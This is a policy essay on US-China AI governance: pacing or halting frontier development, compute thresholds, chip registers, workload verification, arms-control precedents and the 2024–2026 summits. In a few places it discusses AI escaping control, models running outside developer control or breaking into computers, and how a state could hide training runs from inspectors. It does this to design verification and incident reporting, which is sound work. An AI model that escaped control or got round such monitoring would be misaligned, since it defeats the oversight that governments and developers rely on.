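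**Testing before release** might go through a global standards body and cover cyberattacks and biological threats. Chinese companies already need a security assessment for many public services, so the new requirements would be different tests and sharing the results with foreigners. Cheating on the tests would achieve little, because other countries could test the model themselves once it was on sale. But tests before release would miss models that a company keeps for itself. Covering those would require inspectors inside the companies, which would no longer be an easy request.

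**The speed limit** is the point at which cheating starts to bring an advantage. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. That is true only if both sides slow down. Suppose that AI systems improve threefold a year at the permitted speed and tenfold at full speed. A cheater's systems would be 1.8 times as good as a compliant rival's after six months and 11 times as good after two years. AI can also help design better AI, whereas missiles could not design better missiles. And cheating is harder to detect, because satellite images could reveal the number of missile silos but cannot show which model wrote a company's code.

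The simplest speed limit is probably a waiting period like Anthropic's voluntary 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. Even if six more generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the capability level he fears, the waits would add at most 84 days. On the same assumption, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would be shorter, because developers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

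**Full pacing** has no settled meaning. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when AI above a given capability level appears, in one country or everywhere. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects that nobody knows how to do this, but he prefers it to a pause because development might resume in worse conditions afterwards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

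The US may have less to lose from pacing AI development than it thinks. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US's main advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, which matters more than a few months' lead in research and would survive a slower pace. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently second. The lasting compute lead that would reassure the US would therefore make the deal less acceptable to China.

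### MIRI's draft for a halt

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a detailed version of the most demanding request, a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold and about a quarter of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1, its well-known model from early 2025. People could keep using the more capable models that already exist.

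Members would find the existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and move any group larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth) into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, at least until the chips could reliably report their own use.

Even with limits on compute, people could find ways to build more capable AI with the compute they have, so the draft also bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that would help someone evade the checks. Scher and colleagues think this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for members to interview them and protect whistleblowers among them. Inspectors would also check the methods used in permitted training runs, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research.

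If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also gives a reason for pursuing countries that never signed. It estimates that an American pause would buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would buy perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. The halt might last for decades. One possible condition for ending it is a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which are problems in getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

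The research ban looks weaker now that AI does so much of the companies' programming. The draft lets existing models keep running, so a government could have a few dozen people direct thousands of copies of a permitted model to do forbidden research. Interviewing researchers would reveal little of this work. Scher and colleagues anticipated the problem, writing that once AI can substantially automate its own development, an agreement must control what people do with finished models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more invasive measures.

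### A slowdown in the open

*AI 2040*, which American forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends slowing AI development instead of halting it. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its six writers, said in Axios' *First look* that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

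It takes the opposite approach to research from MIRI's, with companies publishing everything except their model weights. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, roughly, anyone could see what an AI researcher can see and run the same experiments. Governments would discuss anything that worried them and perhaps agree to ban it. As Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, with no single global regulator. The two sides would also deliberately remain able to destroy each other's computers.

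What a secret project could achieve depends on whether AI development is halted or only slowed. During a halt, it would take the lead with its first improvement on the last permitted model. During a slowdown, it would have to outpace legal projects with far more chips, and Rodriguez and Cox report the claim that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up. That seems plausible while the legal projects keep advancing. But the secret project could also use every published method, and if the legal developers paused because something frightened them, it would have the best methods in the world and no competition.

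Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Showing research to inspectors but not to competitors could reduce this conflict. Washington would give up less, and rivals would be less likely to learn that they were nearly level, which is the dangerous case in Armstrong's model.

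### Allies against a common danger

As evidence that even rivals might accept such measures, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) cites wartime alliances between enemies. Britain joined the Soviet Union against Hitler, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan.

MIRI thinks an alliance is a better model for a halt than nuclear non-proliferation, the more familiar comparison. Non-proliferation stops a weapon from spreading but lets the countries that have it keep it, whereas MIRI wants nobody, including the superpowers, to build superintelligence. Deterrence also fits badly, because some powerful people believe they could win the race and would not be afraid to try. An alliance aims to defeat a threat, which justifies large sacrifices. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output. Allies also plan for what happens after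 the threat is defeated, as they did at Bretton Woods in 1944, and MIRI wants governments to use a halt to prepare for when the halt ends.

MIRI concedes that people could reasonably doubt whether the threat from AI is clear, external or possible to defeat. The first doubt seems the most damaging. Germany's invasions settled the argument about Hitler's intentions, but an AI might give no comparable proof that it would escape control until it had done so. The historical cases also show that a common enemy does not produce trust. Soviet agents copied the Manhattan Project's secrets while the Soviet Union and the United States were allies, and China's civil war resumed in earnest within a year of Japan's defeat. Fear of superintelligence might get the United States and China to sign an agreement, but each would still want to check on the other.

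### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is 40% of an H100's peak speed. In 180 days, or about 1.56 × 10⁷ seconds, one chip does

4 × 10¹⁴ × 1.56 × 10⁷ ≈ 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing the size of a training run by this figure gives the number of chips. The table assumes that a chip costs $31,000 and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking.

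| Training run | Chips for 180 days | Cost of chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | $5 million | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | $500 million | 22 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 160,000 | $5 billion | 220 megawatts |

A site with 160,000 chips needs as much electricity as a small city, and satellite images would probably show its cooling equipment and power lines. A project with 16,000 chips could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre, which is worrying because a training run on that many chips would reportedly have been enough for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The 160 chips needed for a run at MIRI's limit would fit in one room and use about as much power as a supermarket, so nobody would find them from outside.

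By this arithmetic, MIRI's 16-chip allowance works fairly well. Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would pass 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring is supposed to begin, in 18 days. Ten groups of 16 working together over the internet could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months, although each group would look legal by itself.

Better algorithms make training runs easier to hide every year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the number of chips needed to match today's runs would shrink as follows.

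| Capability of today's run at | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | 53 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 5,300 | 1,800 | 600 | 66 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 160,000 | 53,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 | 660 |

Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same researchers, one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. The trend could also steepen if AI speeds up the research.

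Governments could lower their limits threefold each year to compensate, but they would soon be regulating gaming computers. This is the best argument for MIRI's research ban, despite its weaknesses. Without a ban, any limit low enough to prevent very capable models would, within a few years, be too low to check from outside.

### Finding the chips

Verification would start with a register of advanced AI chips. Because so few factories make these chips, governments could record each chip's serial number when it leaves the factory and require every buyer to report a resale. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The register should track total computing power as well as the number of chips, since newer chips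 are more powerful.

A register of new chips would miss those already sold, and people who bought smuggled chips will not volunteer the serial numbers. Scher and colleagues point out that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, so the old stock remains important even as new chips are produced, contrary to what some people expect. Sixteen thousand hidden chips are as useful to a cheat when the rest of the world has fifty million as when it has far fewer.

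Response times could also help to verify where chips are. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares this approach with physical visits, which could begin at once but require access to the building. The owner of a smuggled chip could leave it offline, so a failure to reply would have to count as a reason to investigate.

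Each country would then declare its data centres, with their locations, power supply and number of chips. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of AI compute sits in large sites that owners could declare. If the world's AI chips equalled 20 million H100s, the remaining 1% would equal 200,000, more than enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Those chips are scattered among many owners, but a determined government could collect the ones on its territory.

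Inspectors would then compare the declarations with what they found. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 catalogue, also includes visits to chip factories and to AI developers, where inspectors would interview staff and examine code and training records. An agreement would need short-notice inspections of undeclared sites too, because a country could otherwise evade it by using a building it had not declared.

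### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors cannot police a large declared site through periodic visits. A gigawatt data centre with 500,000 newer chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 33 minutes and 10²⁶ in a little over two days, so an inspector who came once a month would see nothing unusual. The operator could cheat by misreporting part of the site's work, without needing a secret facility.

The size of run that inspectors can detect therefore depends on how precise their audits are. Over 180 days, a 10²⁷ run would use 13% of the gigawatt site's chips, a 10²⁶ run 1.3%, and a 10²⁴ run about one chip in 8,000. With the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect from robust audits, inspectors would catch the 10²⁷ run and miss the other two.

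They could do better by watching how the chips communicate. In training, thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering customers' questions usually involves small groups of chips. Inspectors could tap the network cables, measure power use, and limit the connections between groups so that no large training run could spread across them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed* lists more specific claims that such tools might confirm, for example that a data centre is running a particular model that has passed its tests, or that training follows agreed code and data.

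Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the logged work and see whether the results match. If a fraction f of the log is false and they rerun n pieces, their chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the log were false, 300 checks would give a 95% chance of catching a false entry. Since the samples would contain trade secrets, a sealed computer inside the data centre should do the rerun and report only whether the results match. Both sides would need proof that the computer had erased its memory afterwards. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes trusted and confidential checks of this kind as a way to reduce the risk of an AI arms race.

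The readiness of verification tools is a bigger obstacle than their cost. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware cost at single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre, or at most $600 million for a $60 billion site. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Few governments would shut down the computers behind their banks and hospitals, so the lack of ready tools also makes a pause politically harder.

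The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that earlier verification systems took decades to build. A coalition can start without waiting for China. IFP recommends that the United States coordinate construction of one fully verifiable data centre, pay for research on verification, and have intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without anyone's permission.

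### What to ask for first

Until those tools exist, a coalition would do best to ask for things it can check without them. Public models should refuse to help with biological weapons, and developers should test models before anyone, including their own staff, uses them. Both countries could start declaring large data centres and registering new chips before they agree on any limit, because the records would take years to become reliable.

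A cap on data centre construction would be another early candidate. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests limiting how many gigawatts of new capacity each country may build. The cap would be crude, since algorithms would keep improving and the United States would keep its larger stock of chips, but countries could check compliance with today's methods, using satellites and electricity records. China would presumably want a larger allowance than the United States.

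The speed limit should come next, with evaluators from each side living near the other's main laboratories. Amodei calls resident evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing. American companies have accepted evaluators they chose themselves, but accepting Chinese ones would be a much bigger step, and DeepSeek would be no more willing to accept Americans. Evaluators from a country that both governments trust might be easier to admit, though they would need expertise and protection from pressure by either side.

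### Three attempts at arms control

In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere and inspect the rest, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

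The dispute was largely about who should take a risk first. Under the order the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had the only bombs. A coalition would repeat the mistake if it asked China to accept inspectors now in return for American limits later. Small simultaneous steps would be safer. For example, each country could open one large data centre to inspectors on the same day, then a second after both inspections had gone well.

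The International Atomic Energy Agency uses accounts, seals and cameras to check that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and tries to notice if that much goes missing. An AI agency could set a similar threshold for chips, but would have to lower it every year.

The system's worst failure was missing an undeclared weapons programme in Iraq, run partly at a site that inspectors had been visiting regularly. Inspectors discovered it after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments then agreed to let inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, which can reveal the particles that secret uranium enrichment leaves on walls and clothes. Inspectors of AI would depend more on records, electricity use and informants, because secret training leaves no such particles.

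Most of these safeguards also apply to countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China are the AI equivalent of nuclear powers. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better guide to how two such powers can inspect each other. For 13 years, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither side had to show the other how it built missiles. Network taps at the edge of a data centre could work the same way.

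The Biological Weapons Convention shows that, without inspections, a state can sign a ban and secretly break it for years. The 1972 treaty provided no way to check compliance. The Soviet Union signed it, then expanded its weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western agencies suspected the truth, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

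That history should lower expectations of whistleblowers. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet programme, yet it took well over a decade for one of its leading scientists to reach the West. The state vetted them, watched them and told many of them little. A report would have come much sooner if each person had had an independent 1% chance of making one in a given year, since even 500 such people would almost certainly produce one within a year. A secret AI project might need only 30 people, which on the same assumption gives a 26% chance of a report each year. Whistleblowers are still worth protecting and paying, as one source among several.

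### Whether democracies keep their word better

Studies disagree about whether democracies keep treaties more reliably than other states. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) found that non-democracies were more likely to break alliance commitments. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Gartzke and Gleditsch, 2004) concluded that democracies were more likely to break them, partly because democratic majorities change. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons, 2000) examined promises about currency rules and found that the rule of law predicted compliance, while democracy by itself did not.

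Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that autocratic leaders whose colleagues can remove them make threats about as credibly as elected leaders do, but personal dictators do not. If she is right, Chinese promises may have become less dependable as Xi has gathered power. None of these studies looked at secret weapons programmes, so they are weak evidence about AI.

The type of regime probably matters more for detecting violations. American reporters, courts and legislators might expose a secret training run, and an engineer who spoke to them would have some legal protection, whereas a Chinese engineer would risk prison. To be equally confident about both countries, the coalition would need more access in China, but China is very unlikely to accept a treaty that gives foreign inspectors greater rights there than its own inspectors have in the United States. Equal inspection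 rights would still help the coalition more than China, because China can already learn a good deal from the American press.

Chinese negotiators will worry more that the United States will openly withdraw than that it will secretly cheat. In 2018 it left the Iran nuclear deal while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. So China would have good reason to ask for benefits that a new president could not take back, such as chips delivered in advance.

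## Conducting the negotiations

The United States and China have held only a few official talks on AI, which have produced promises to communicate but no limits on what either country may build. The two governments often describe the same meeting differently, so a coalition should treat a point as agreed only if both reported it.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to "setting up the table" and finds no major agreement in the public record.

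In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, which makes it the firmest commitment the two countries have made on AI. But it didn't define control or provide any means of verification, and both governments gave up little by making it, because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. Two months earlier in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a broader blueprint on military AI that contained a similar principle and had the support of about 60 countries. China was evidently more willing to make the promise to the United States than to a large conference.

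Official talks on AI then lapsed for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went so long without them. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something more specific, a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The short Chinese statement did not mention a protocol.

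The first round of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in the United States in September, as part of regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Expectations for the summit that followed were low. Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

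Xi's state visit still produced two agreements on AI. The governments established a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) matches the White House wording on both points almost exactly. The Chinese list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries are to conclude "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

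*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's list uses "AI" throughout. The difference could cause trouble in a treaty, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers use it more narrowly. A limit on "super intelligence" could therefore cover every chatbot in his sense but no existing system in theirs.

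### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries the official Chinese account. In it, Xi asks for more coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and Trump asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The account mentions neither guardrails nor an agreement on military AI.

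The American accounts go further. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on joint guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had not discussed what superintelligence means, and that they had agreed to maintain the trade truce, which Reuters expected them to settle in December. BigGo is a news aggregator, so its reports deserve little weight.

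The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered "major" military actions. A drone that chose one target by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

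| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | Only in American accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Concern about China's misuse of AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue between governments | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, a further exchange in November, an incident channel | Agreement on the term "super intelligence" |
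| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A wish for more cooperation on AI | Joint guardrails; humans involved in military decisions |

Bessent could still be right despite China's silence, because official Chinese accounts are selective and Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent described. But China published its promise on nuclear weapons in 2024, and it has published no such promise here. A change in military rules would be better evidence. In June, Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, according to Brookings. If the Shenzhen promise appeared in that directive and in a Chinese military order, a coalition could start to rely on it.

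At the APEC leaders' meeting on the same day, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is consistent with his talk of guardrails, because the administration will discuss risks with Beijing but rejects any international body with authority over American AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made the same distinction in September, when he said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry, by contrast, wants the UN to be the main channel and the talks with Washington to run alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), but neither position commits anybody to a limit.

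Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The summit is an unpromising place for a wider agreement because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Other places to talk

The UN's scientific panel can give rival governments a common set of facts. It has 40 members from every region, and its co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report, in July, found that AI agents' capacity for software work was doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, to keep the panel out of politics. That makes its findings easier for Beijing and Washington to accept, but leaves others to decide what to do about them.

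The UN's Global Dialogue lets all 193 member states speak. The United States took part only at the working level in Geneva, and the UN has so far authorised just one more session. The Dialogue could win wider acceptance for a US–China agreement but is unlikely to produce one. Participants in a Brookings discussion in July doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific. One suggestion was that they work together on responding to incidents involving models with published weights.

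The G7 can prepare a common position among democracies. At Évian in June, its leaders discussed incident sharing and supply chains, but their commitments on AI mostly concerned children's safety. The summit's texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own scheme for getting developers to report on their safety practices. China is not a member, so the democracies would have to present any agreed position to Beijing through another channel.

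China's World AI Conference, held in Shanghai in July, is useful mainly because officials from democracies can meet Chinese developers there as well as ministry officials. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was more about appearances than commitments. APEC may be a better place for quiet work, because its digital ministers already meet and it includes China and Russia as well as Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Taiwan.

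Unofficial meetings can go further because participants don't commit their governments to anything. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Andrew Yao, since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Governments could use such work as a first draft, although it doesn't settle how to verify compliance.

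A coalition could use unofficial talks that include former officials to test an offer that no government yet wants to make in public. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing among former officials, academics and people from industry. Bessent chose to give his main speech before Shenzhen to the same committee, so its members can probably get ideas to serving officials.

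### Coalition first, or talks first?

One view is that democracies should organise before they negotiate with China. They could then offer it access to the whole group's chips and markets, and it could not play one member off against another. They could also show that they had already placed binding limits on their own developers, much as rich countries cut CFCs first under the Montreal Protocol.

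The main argument for talking first is that a coalition with real rules could take years to build, while AI companies release new models every few months. China also already objects to exclusive blocs, and a finished coalition would give it more reason to recruit members for its own.

Experience so far doesn't support delaying talks until a coalition is in place. The United States and China agreed on their dialogue in May 2026, when no coalition with safety rules existed, and the talks continued when Pax Silica took in ten new members the next month. But those talks have dealt only with communication, so they can't show how much bargaining power democracies would need to negotiate a limit.

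NATO faced a similar choice over nuclear missiles in Europe. In December 1979 it decided to deploy new American missiles while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting them. The Soviet delegation walked out when the first missiles arrived in 1983 but returned in 1985, and the 1987 treaty abolished the whole class of missiles. Allied unity probably helped, although the outcome also depended on a new Soviet leader whom nobody had foreseen. A coalition on AI should also expect at least one walkout. It could pass its own rules while talks continue, and tell China from the start what China would have to do for each restriction to be lifted.

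### Should Washington negotiate alone?

Two governments can usually agree faster than ten, and can keep a secret better. The United States and China also have most of the world's AI compute, so they could slow frontier AI development considerably by themselves. The Trump administration prefers bilateral talks.

America's allies have good reasons to worry about direct US–China talks. Washington might relax chip controls that Dutch and Japanese companies had lost sales to uphold. A US–China cap on training could also become a rule that nobody else may build frontier AI, and Europe's new laboratory would learn of it only afterwards. At Reykjavik in 1986, President Reagan discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons with Mikhail Gorbachev without first consulting the Western Europeans, whose defence depended on them. Margaret Thatcher flew to Camp David the next month to get reassurances.

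The agreement also needs allied cooperation. Chinese companies rent computers in other countries, and inspectors would need those countries' permission to visit the sites. The 1987 missile treaty had the same problem because some American missiles were on allied soil. The United States negotiated alone but briefed its allies regularly through a special NATO group. The five European countries that hosted the missiles then signed a separate agreement to let Soviet inspectors in.

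The talks on Iran's nuclear programme combined the formats differently. Secret meetings between American and Iranian officials in Oman made a breakthrough possible, and a larger group, including Britain, France and Germany, then completed an interim agreement in November 2013. France improved the terms by objecting to an early draft and getting it tightened.

On AI, Washington will probably have to lead the negotiations, but allies should make three requests now, while they are easy to grant. They should ask to see American proposals before China does, to have places in any technical group, and to receive copies of incident alerts, since a model that escapes in California or Hangzhou may well cause damage in Germany. If Washington refuses, the allies can still talk to Beijing themselves. Britain brought the United States and China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and both signed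 the declaration.

### Keeping trade and chips in or out

AI talks are already tied to trade. The first round took place inside the trade consultations, and Bessent handles both subjects. A good argument for this link is that China wants chips and lower tariffs much more than it wants discussions about loss of control, so a negotiator who can offer chips and tariff cuts has something to exchange for restraint. The trade talks also provided a venue for restarting the AI dialogue after the two-year gap.

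However, AI can easily lose out to subjects that bring quicker rewards. George Chen, a consultant in Shenzhen for the summit, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that a farm deal could help Trump at home after his party's losses in the midterm elections (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The trade truce also runs out on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI talks could too.

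Mixing subjects in one negotiation can also discourage honesty. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that the agenda would cover both the risks of frontier AI and the protection of intellectual property. A Chinese engineer who explains to American officials how a model went wrong might also be giving them evidence that it was copied from an American one.

Separate talks would also be vulnerable to political disputes that have little to do with their subject. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks and cancelled several military ones because the speaker of the US House, Nancy Pelosi, had visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to the island.

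The incident channel for alerts should have its own staff and keep working through any dispute, as the Moscow hotline did. Limits on AI should be negotiated together with chips, because chips are the main thing the coalition can offer in return. Whoever leads that negotiation must be able to deliver the chips. The Commerce Department controls chip exports, and Bessent had to play down his differences over them with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Chinese negotiators will hesitate to make concessions for an export licence that another department may refuse.

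### Start with alerts or with limits?

Alerts are easier to start with because neither country has to give up any capability. They also meet an immediate need. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing might mistake the breach for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

The Cold War offers some support for this order. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, agreed in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972. But the hotline may not have led to the treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, which would have made them readier for both kinds of agreement.

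China's record with hotlines is also poor. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing tends to withhold communication when relations are bad, which is when an incident channel matters most.

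The AI channel also lacks basic details. The White House did not say what counts as an incident, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A workable first list of incidents might include a model running outside its developer's control, a model breaking into computers in the other country, and the theft of frontier model weights.

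Even through a good channel, governments can pass on only what they know. The American state laws give developers days to report an incident, and OpenAI needed days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own test. An alert within an hour therefore requires a domestic law that makes companies report almost immediately. Democracies could write such a law and agree on a shared definition of an incident without China. California and New York already coordinate on defining incidents, and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has a classification they could build on.

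The argument for starting with limits is that leaders may settle for alerts instead. They can announce a channel, take the credit and stop there. The first round of talks came four months after the agreement in Beijing. If each further step took as long, a ten-step negotiation would end in 2030. But a limit agreed quickly, without inspectors or definitions, would have the weaknesses of the Biological Weapons Convention.

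A third possibility is to start with talks between experts. In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four Communist countries spent seven weeks in Geneva working out how to detect nuclear tests. Political talks on a ban began that autumn. New American data soon showed that underground explosions were harder to detect than the experts had thought. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, but by then the governments knew which ban they could verify.

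Experts at a similar meeting on AI could compare ways of monitoring data centres and testing models, with specialists from allied countries on the Western side. Bessent has said he expects the two countries to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), so he may already have accepted part of the idea. The incident channel could open immediately, while the experts worked to a deadline set before the leaders' next meeting after Miami. Negotiators could then start with the limits that the experts thought both sides could verify.

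### Signs that the talks are failing or only for show

Friendly language is a poor guide, since the warmest summit of 2026, in Shenzhen, produced the least agreement between the two accounts. These signs would tell a coalition more:

- Nobody knows whom to call. Each government should name an official responsible for the incident channel, with deputies who answer at night. Neither had publicly done so shortly before Shenzhen.
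- There is no common text. The September agreements at least have matching sentences in both records. The guardrails and the promise about military decisions do not.
- Only diplomats and trade officials attend. Serious talks on testing or verification would need people from the American and Chinese testing institutes, and eventually from the companies.
- The governments describe the same meeting differently and don't correct each other. A disagreement over wording is normal for a day or two. If it lasts for weeks, one side has probably claimed more than it got.
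- Promised meetings leave no trace. Both governments announced an exchange for November, and each should be able to give its date, its participants and the next item on its agenda.
- Nobody tests the channel. Officials should send practice alerts every month, including at weekends, and record how long the reply takes.
- A real incident becomes public and the other government learns of it from the news.
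- Each summit announces the same dialogue again, with no new task or deadline.

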